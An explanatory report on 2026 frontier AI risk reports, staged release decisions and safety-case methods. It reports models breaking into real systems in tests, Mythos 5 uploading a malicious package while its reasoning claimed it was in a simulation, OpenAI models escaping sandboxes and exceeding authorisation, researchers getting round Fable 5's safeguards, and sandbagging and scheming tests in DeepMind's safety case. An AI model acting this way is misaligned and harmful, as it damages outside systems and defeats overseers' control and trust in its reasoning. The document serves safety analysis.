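On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during security tests, after a contractor's test environment was misconfigured and left connected to the internet. Five days later AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

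A later assessment by Anthropic singled out a case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was not, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it still attacked.

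These incidents affect at least three parts of the tree. The first is the harm from known misalignment, since a model that attacks real systems to finish a task can do damage without any hidden aim. The second is Claim 1. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but if a model's written reasoning doesn't match what it seems to know, reading that reasoning is a less reliable way to check on it. The third is mitigation. Mowshowitz asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?" He counts 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access, and Anthropic noticed the break-ins only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests.

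Anthropic raised the overall rating because it had become more uncertain, without tracing the change through the tree in this way. It said the arguments probably still supported "very low". This amounts to adding a branch for a flawed analysis, in words instead of numbers. This was sensible, since the incidents had surprised the company, but outsiders can't tell from the new rating which factor got worse or what Anthropic would have to find before lowering the rating again.

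Mowshowitz also points out that the total risk couldn't be "very low", because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. This holds even before considering the incidents, unless "low" means something different in Claim 8.

### Pathways that nobody listed

Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, covers the residual branch. Anthropic thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and identified eight pathways. For each, it argues that the pathway is unlikely or that safeguards would stop the harm in time.

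Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but not for the purpose Anthropic uses it for. In his view, defences against the eight pathways would be strong evidence only if the pathways were a "held out test set". Machine-learning researchers test a model on problems kept out of its training, because good results on problems it has already seen prove little. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then worked out a defence against each, so its success with them is weak evidence of how it would handle a pathway not on the list.

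However, Bowman described the pilot's nine pathways as representative, and safeguards such as monitoring and access limits don't depend on the exact route a model takes. A model that took a pathway not on the list might still have to get past them. Anthropic could test this by asking outsiders for pathways it had not considered and checking how many the existing safeguards would block.

The definition of the threat may exclude more risks than the list of pathways does. Anthropic concentrates on intentional harm, and Mowshowitz argues that the failures at OpenAI mostly involved incidental harm. Models pursuing their tasks corrupted part of the training process without intending to sabotage safety research, but the effect on that research could be as bad as if they had. It is unclear whether such an event belongs to a listed pathway, an unlisted one or none, and branches are supposed to settle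 such questions.

He has a similar worry about the boundary between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context that triggers bad behaviour could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model might misbehave throughout its real work, yet it would count as context-dependent because testers never saw the misbehaviour. In the table, it would get a higher P but the more optimistic U from Claim 5, although the U from Claim 6 would fit it better.

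The branch for engineered misalignment rests on two arguments. Planting a hidden flaw that survives training and escapes detection is difficult, and few people would want to cause a catastrophe, because they would suffer too. The second argument is weaker because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended.

### What "low" means

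Anthropic does not strictly define "very low", "low" or "medium", which is why Mowshowitz calls the conclusion "kind of vibey". He would lean towards "medium", but he and Anthropic might be using different labels for the same probability.

Anthropic has also used these terms inconsistently. In June 2026, it corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. The summary had given the alignment risk as "low", while the main text had "very low". Less than two months later, the risk report, which covers the same model, put the overall risk at "low". A reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or increased a hundredfold with the August change.

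Multiplying the factors makes the vagueness worse. Suppose "low" could mean anything from 0.01 to 0.1. For known misalignment, P is close to 1 and both other factors are low, so the product could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01. That range includes 0.0005, the limit in the invented release decision, so two people could accept every rating in the row and still disagree about whether the model passes.

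The factors are also different kinds of quantity. P is a probability and U is a fraction, but H is an amount of harm, so a low P is not comparable to a low H. A "very low" P may or may not be small enough to offset a huge H in the formula, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

Verbal ratings have some advantages over numbers. Anthropic has no record of catastrophes to estimate a rate from, and a figure such as 0.0009 would imply far more precision than the company has. The Reactor Safety Study drew criticism for that kind of precision. Anthropic could avoid it and still be specific by publishing a range for each word, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for "low", and saying which factors it considers too uncertain to rate. Readers could then check the multiplication, and later reports could show which range had changed.

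### METR's review

The evaluator METR has reviewed several of these reports. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, as described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had more access than in any of its previous evaluations and agreed that the risk was very low. For the February 2026 report, METR also saw an unredacted version and other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in places.

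The review of the August report, published on 20 October, was a smaller exercise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic engaged them before announcing broader access for independent evaluators, so they did not have that access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some details after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

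In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. These judgements are compatible, because a reviewer can find a conclusion plausible for reasons other than those in the report. But METR's agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence than it was in 2025. Someone who has only the report can check whether its claims support the conclusion, but can't easily discover that a monitor was switched off or that a test measured the wrong thing. Anthropic itself took about a year to notice the missing filters on contractors' chats.

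So METR had less to work with for the report in which the models were more capable and Anthropic was less sure of its arguments. A METR staff member did separately test Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, all less severe than those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz is not entirely reassured, since Anthropic already knew of worse ones.

The report had two other possible checks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review but had not done so when the report came out. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and published the result. The review included the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests specifically, which would weaken Claim 3. This concern is reasonable, but Claude is hardly an independent judge of whether similar models are hiding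 something.

Anthropic also planned to have METR independently review the cybersecurity incidents. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work. With the transcripts and test results, outside reviewers could try to refute Claim 1 directly, for example by training a model to hide a known flaw and checking whether Anthropic's own tests find it.

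## Release decisions made in stages in 2026

Developers have to decide who gets access each time a model or its safeguards change, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made many of these decisions in public. Anthropic's August ratings covered one model available to outside customers and another available only to its own staff.

Placed in order, the decisions form two decision trees. The companies announced their decisions and usually gave a reason, but the trees and the condition named at each fork are reconstructions. The trees have no branch probabilities because the companies' reasons concerned what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked, not how likely harm was.

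### Anthropic: one model, two kinds of access

On 7 April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Anthropic thought the software industry needed time to prepare. The company published a 244-page system card, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was its first for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic also made wider access conditional on building good enough safeguards.

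By 9 June Anthropic believed it had the safeguards it needed for a general release. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards that pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to the existing partners with some of those safeguards lifted. The safeguards had improved since April, but the underlying model was no safer. In testing, Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows.

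Three days later the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This was the only fallback it could carry out, and it was much broader than the order required.

The government restricted Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon got it to search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic called the technique narrow. Alberto's *Fable is Back* quotes the company's finding that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. This was an argument about marginal risk, but the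 government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique.

Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the technique now fails about 99% of the time, and that a government testing unit evaluated both the old and the new safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The safety of the new release therefore depends less on the 99% figure than on Anthropic's claim that whatever gets through is either based on public information or of no real help to an attacker.

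| Date | Decision | Documented reason | Condition, as reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview for partners only | The software industry needs time to prepare | Have defenders had time to fix the flaws? |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for existing partners | New safeguards divert risky requests | Are the safeguards good enough for public use? |
| 12 June | Both suspended | National security, after Amazon's report | Has someone got round the safeguards? |
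| 26 June | Mythos 5 back for some US organisations | "Significant progress" in talks with the government | Does the government trust these users? |
| 30 June | Controls on both lifted | A new filter blocks the technique | Does the repair work? |
| August | Model 2 stays internal | Anthropic had no plans to release it | None |

The condition on 12 June is the least satisfactory. Someone will always find a way round some safeguard, so the condition should depend on how serious the weakness is. Nobody had settled beforehand how serious it had to be for a developer to withdraw the model. Anthropic has proposed a framework for rating such weaknesses and says that no agreed framework existed.

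Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. No document suggests that it failed a safety test. Staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data. Internal use is therefore also a form of release, with the risks that the August report tried to rate.

Anthropic still separates public users from vetted ones. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are again the same underlying model, and security teams and life scientists must pass a verification programme to get the Mythos version.

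### OpenAI: pauses before release

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners and delayed the wider release because the US government had asked it to. The government was reportedly worried about cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 could return within days* reports that OpenAI expected full clearance to take some weeks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a review process defined in law instead of case-by-case decisions. Without such a process, a developer can include "the government approves" in its decision tree but can't work out what evidence the government would accept.

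OpenAI's later decisions mostly concerned models it had not released. In July it paused internal use of an experimental model that kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* describes how the model posted to public code repositories although its instructions limited it to Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed limited use. That month it also disclosed that models had escaped a sandbox during testing and broken into Hugging Face. Any analysis that treated a sandbox as nearly certain to hold was therefore wrong.

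On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. "Critical" is the higher of two danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks.

Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so two separate findings, one about containment and one about capability, led to the same branch.

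OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some conditions for resuming paused work. Work involving Astra had to move to more strongly isolated systems, and much of it stayed paused until the move. The largest planned training run remained on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The document does not state how much evidence would be enough to start the large run.

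If monitoring during training detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

The stronger containment also failed. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company now has a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

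OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off: a model that stops at every obstacle is safe but lazy, and this one was less lazy than its predecessors. A decision tree that branched only on dangerous capabilities would not have identified the problem.

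| Date | Decision | Documented reason | Condition, as reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 for partners first | The government asked for a delay | Does the government approve? |
| July | Internal use of an experimental model paused, then partly resumed | The model got round restrictions, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses | Does the sandbox hold? |
| August | Two-week training pause, largest run on hold | Containment needed work, and Astra might have Critical capability | Are the safeguards strong enough for models like Astra? |
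| September | 11-day halt | A model reached the internet | Does the stronger containment hold? |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra held back | It did not stay reliably within its authorisation | Does the model behave well enough? |

These decisions roughly fit a general process that OpenAI described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The process divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's alignment. Once the model has wider access, alignment and controls on the whole system become more important.

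The reviews therefore assess different things. Good behavior in a sandbox with no internet is weak evidence of how a model would behave with a live connection. Analysts need a new estimate of the chance that it passes the second review, based on evidence from conditions like those it will face.

### What is public about OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's November account lists safety cases among its new processes. The company had explained in September what it meant by the term, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

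The September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should clean their training data, penalise models that cheat, keep records that nobody can alter, and attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level that blocks further progress. This level is a branch condition, although the developer still has to choose it.

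These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, so a safety case that followed them would not justify a release. They also describe what a safety case should contain but do not provide one for any particular model.

Outside assessors will see more than the public. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose work it says will complement its safety cases. One of them, Transluce, will get safety case documentation during a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. A second study planned for early 2027 would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims:

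- Training did not reward models for subverting oversight.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These would fit into an argument tree, and they resemble the claims in Anthropic's report. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Someone would have to check that before outsiders could rely on the company's safety reviews.

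### Conditions written in advance

Most large developers have published some conditions before they know a model's test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 company policies. Nine use capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

OpenAI's policy can be drawn as a short decision tree. If a model reaches the "High" level, the company will not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be sufficient during development. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

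The fork on safeguards is much less definite than the fork on capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The framework gives no probability of harm below which the risk counts as sufficiently small. Fortune reports that the framework committed OpenAI to a pause at the Critical level. However, the wording lets development continue if the safeguards are good enough, and some of the work on Astra continued in August.

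Test results are also often unclear, which a yes-or-no fork doesn't allow for. OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a yes for Astra. Anthropic had done much the same in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still working out whether the model needed them. This is a sensible default when a false alarm causes only some delay and inconvenience. But more models will get unclear results as the tests become too easy for them. Anthropic was already less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

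Anthropic moved away from fixed conditions in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company had previously agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, then softened that language. Its new Responsible Scaling Policy replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement for a strong argument that a model is safe. The company reasoned that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones continued.

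In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now judges its own arguments and no longer has a fixed gate before release. He has some sympathy with the view that nobody can list every red line in advance, but thinks the old levels were meant to bind the company when keeping its promise went against its interests.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Two months after weakening its commitments, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities, even though, by Mowshowitz's account, the new policy no longer covered cyber operations. The company was therefore willing to restrict a model without a rule requiring it. OpenAI slowed work on Astra when test results triggered a threshold it had published. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its own guardrails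 made a similar pause unnecessary. Outsiders could check OpenAI's decision against the published threshold, but had much less to check Anthropic's against.

### Clauses on rivals' models

Some policies let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. This adds a chance branch that the developer does not control. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to rivals' models.

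The clauses vary a good deal. OpenAI's clause requires the company to announce any change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government, but by October 2024 its policy allowed one if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Meta's clause is part of its definition of danger, under which a model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

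The case for such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model. Strict safeguards also cost money and annoy legitimate users, who may move to a less careful competitor. A developer that ignored its rivals could therefore lose money and users without making anyone safer.

The risk a developer adds by relaxing its safeguards depends on whether the same attackers would succeed with both models. In this invented example, an attacker tries both models, and the developer's safeguards fail 2% of the time when strict and 10% when relaxed.

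| Rival's model | Attacker gets help, strict safeguards | Attacker gets help, relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% |
| Fails 30% of the time, independently | 31.4% | 37% |
| Fails 30% of the time, including whenever the developer's model fails | 30% | 30% |
| Fails only 2% of the time, independently | 4% | 11.8% |

The argument for the clauses works fully only in the third row, where everyone who gets past the developer's safeguards could have got the same help from the rival. In the second row, relaxing the safeguards still adds 5.6 percentage points to the chance that an attacker gets help, about 70% of what it would add with no rival. In the last row, the rival's safeguards are as good as the developer's strict ones, so a developer that mistook them for weak and relaxed its own would nearly triple that chance.

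Williams and colleagues point out that comparisons with rivals' models are easy to get wrong, because companies struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities and safeguards, and rivals may keep theirs secret. They also list ways the risk could grow even if the comparison is accurate. Accidents, such as harmful health advice, increase with the number of users. Attackers can combine two models with different strengths. One careless release could also lead several companies to weaken their safeguards at once. They note that no aviation regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

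The strongest objections are to a clause that a company can invoke on its own judgement. OpenAI's promise to announce any change helps, because others can then dispute the comparison. A developer could also include two figures in its tree, the risk its release adds and the total risk including the rival's model. If the added risk is small but the total is above the threshold, the developer has a good reason to ask for regulation, but that doesn't justify calling its release safe.

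### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional, according to the text quoted by METR. The code also requires signatories to develop risk scenarios, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and justify to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The estimate can be in words, such as "unlikely".

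California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they review their assessments and safeguards before a release or extensive internal use. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment with each new frontier model. The law does not prescribe scenarios or a method of estimating risk.

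Neither requires a numerical probability, let alone one for every branch. A developer could probably satisfy both with verbal ratings like Anthropic's. The code is also unclear about when a developer may compare its model with rivals' models. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing comparisons with openly available models when a developer decides how well to protect its own model from theft, but they could not tell whether it allows them when the developer chooses safeguards against other harms.

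In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy written for the two regimes, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is still in the early stages of developing a method for harmful manipulation.

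## Probability trees compared with other forms of safety case

Since neither the EU's code nor California's law requires a developer to estimate the probability of harm, a developer can make its safety case in words. Safety engineers usually draw such a case as an argument tree, in which a link means that one statement supports another, rather than that one event follows another as in a probability tree.

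### Two ways to draw an argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six kinds of box. Goals are claims, strategies show how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and solutions point to the evidence. The other boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in GSN.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is simpler. A claim is a statement about the world, evidence supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE because it is easier for readers new to such diagrams.

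One safety case template is for a developer who wants to show that a model, even without safeguards, isn't capable enough to add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer builds the case by decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, in this case into claims about conventional and novel attacks. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with a similar one that can. For example, "the model is bad at finding security flaws" becomes "the model fails this set of flaw-finding puzzles". A side-claim states what each step assumes, such as that the puzzles resemble real work.

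For conventional attacks, the developer looks for the easiest ways the model could help an attacker. One is making a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at breaking into critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't do this is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. That inference is doubtful because AI abilities are uneven, as the BountyBench results showed.

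Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think that nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical threshold, and that a number would suggest more rigour than exists. By 2026 leading models such as Mythos Preview were too capable for this kind of argument, but developers of weaker models can still use it.

### One claim in both kinds of tree

A developer might claim that a model would not help a non-expert break into a water company's control system. In an argument tree, the developer supports this claim with the model's poor score on hacking puzzles. The developer adds side-claims that the puzzles resemble the real task and that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, and also records reasons for doubt, such as the possibility that the model held back during the test.

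An event tree starts with a non-expert's attempted attack and follows what happens next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-experts make 20 attempts a year, that the model helps them get into the system in 5% of attempts, and that the company fails to stop 10% of those intrusions. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average.

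The argument tree leaves out how often people try, whether the company can stop them and how much damage they do. Someone could accept every claim in it and still not know whether to expect an attack every year or every century. The event tree covers these but leaves out the evidence for its probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the 5% comes from hundreds of tests or from a guess. If the model did hold back during testing and the true figure is 50%, the risk is ten times as high.

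Each probability in an event tree is a claim, so a developer can combine the two methods by attaching a small argument tree to each probability that matters.

### Google DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case by Mary Phuong and colleagues for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. They argued that the model almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

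DeepMind's safety case makes two main claims. The first is that a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it has both stealth that matches the most skilled people's and at least basic situational awareness, the ability to work out its own circumstances and use them. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. A fault tree would put the two abilities under an AND gate, so DeepMind only has to rule out one.

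DeepMind set a high threshold for stealth because it compared AI systems to employees. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do the same.

The company tested the two abilities separately and published the results in the model's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In one of the five stealth tests, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating if an overseer doesn't notice. Most of the 11 situational awareness tests require it to change its own settings. For example, it may have to turn off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

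DeepMind gave the model 50 tries at each test. The model failed every try in eight of the 11 situational awareness tests. Its best result in the other three was 42%, in a test where it had to give itself access to more tools. It also did badly in three of the five stealth tests. It succeeded about 44% of the time in the stealth test that involved sabotaging a decision and about 35% of the time in the one that involved exploiting a pattern in the oversight, which is similar to how often people succeeded. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level at which the company could no longer rule out a serious loss of human control.

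The stealth results are mixed, and a saboteur may need only one method that works. The case therefore relies mostly on the lack of situational awareness. The AND gate also gives less protection than it seems to, because both claims depend on the same kind of test. A model that deliberately did badly on these tests would appear to lack both abilities, so sandbagging would be a common-cause failure here too.

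### What six outside reviewers found

Six people reviewed the case over three months, at about one day a week each, and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, had developed with John Rushby.

Under Assurance 2.0, safety case writers keep looking for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail, until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A defeater may suggest that the claim is false, or only that the evidence doesn't support it, for example because the model may have deliberately underperformed in a test. The writers can refute a defeater, change the system or the claim so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a residual risk and explain why. DeepMind itself listed many defeaters but did not explain why the remaining risk was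 acceptable.

The reviewers found the top claim hard to assess. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

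The reviewers rejected the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is strong. A saboteur who needs only one bad update to get through can make it look like a mistake, and discovering the truth afterwards may not matter.

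The tests were also less varied than they looked. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked whether the model would realise it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests were good evidence for DeepMind's claim, one on covering up a forbidden action and one on getting past a monitor.

To weigh the evidence for each claim, they asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave verbal ratings because the tests overlap and any numbers would be subjective. They rated the results as "moderate" support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that matters, that the model lacks these abilities in real use.

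The difference could change a release decision. In the invented example, a negative test result was eight times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, and it lowered the chance of dangerous capability from 20% to 3%. If the result were only twice as likely for a harmless model, the chance would fall only to 11%, which is above the 10% limit for general release.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was a piece of research. Gemini's model card cites the case, but a version of DeepMind's safety framework published later in 2025 describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

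If DeepMind's safety case was research, its critics may have been harsh to judge it by the standards for a deployment decision. They had little contact with the company. They praised it for publishing its argument and tests, and they thought the gaps were typical of the whole field. But if the case played no part in the deployment decision, a flaw in it could not have delayed the model.

### Confidence in an argument and the probability of harm

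A reader of a safety case may want to know how confident to be in its top claim. Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this for the small fragment of the cyber template in which each of seven parts needed 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall.

The confidence figures for the seven parts, 99.3% each, were combined in two ways. Multiplying them gives 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95, which assumes the parts are independent. Adding the doubts gives a total doubt of at most 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%. This limit holds even if the parts are related, so adding is safer when several parts depend on the same test.

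Such high confidence is especially hard to justify for judgements about the future, and a full safety case would have many more parts. Several different arguments for the same claim might help, because the claim could still be supported if one of them failed. Barrett and colleagues still found it useful to estimate confidence, since trying to do so improves the safety case. It can also help a developer decide which defeaters to investigate first, based on how much each would reduce confidence, how likely it is to hold up and how much work it would take to resolve.

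Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method for the individual estimates. In this method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Language models played all the experts so that anyone could repeat the process and read the reasoning. This makes the numbers easier to check, but the simulated experts, like the panel in the release game, may share blind spots. Using models as experts is a further problem when the question is whether models hide their abilities.

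Confidence in an argument is also different from the probability of harm. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts are right 95% of the time, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are. Even if the forecast is itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun, someone could still ask how much to trust it.

A safety case might claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence in the argument. That leaves a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, but an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so this is not a 5% chance of harm. Suppose the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument failed. The method of Ord and colleagues then gives:

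0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

This is about six times the claimed limit. A developer can't substitute one kind of number for the other, but it can combine them by guessing how bad things would be if the argument failed.

A developer can trade the strength of a safety claim against confidence in it. For example, "at most a 1% chance of serious harm" is easier to defend than "no cyber risk". Readers therefore need to see both the claim and how confident the developer is in it.

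### A safety case with a number at the top

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried putting the probability of harm in the top claim of a safety case. Their example was RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the trial, some playing safety experts and others the decision-maker.

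The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. The team divided this allowance among three causes:

- Human malice gets 1 in 20,000.
- Mistakes by the agent get 1 in 40,000.
- Scheming by the agent gets 1 in 40,000.

These figures add up to 1 in 10,000 because each possible harm belongs to exactly one cause. If an incident had several causes, the team assigned it to the main one, but they had not tested this rule on such incidents.

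The figures are a budget, and the team had no evidence yet that RobotCorp could stay within it. The team did not explain where the 1 in 10,000 figure came from or estimate their confidence in the claim. They left malice and mistakes, which account for three-quarters of the budget, to other safety cases that they did not write. They also assigned the entire scheming allowance to harm done through the robots' software, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems.

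The company could not check the total by waiting to see what happens. To be 95% confident that a risk is below 1 in 40,000, the company would need about 120,000 three-month periods without harm, or 30,000 years of operation. Robots made in a three-month period may also run for years, and the team counts any harm over the robots' lifetime.

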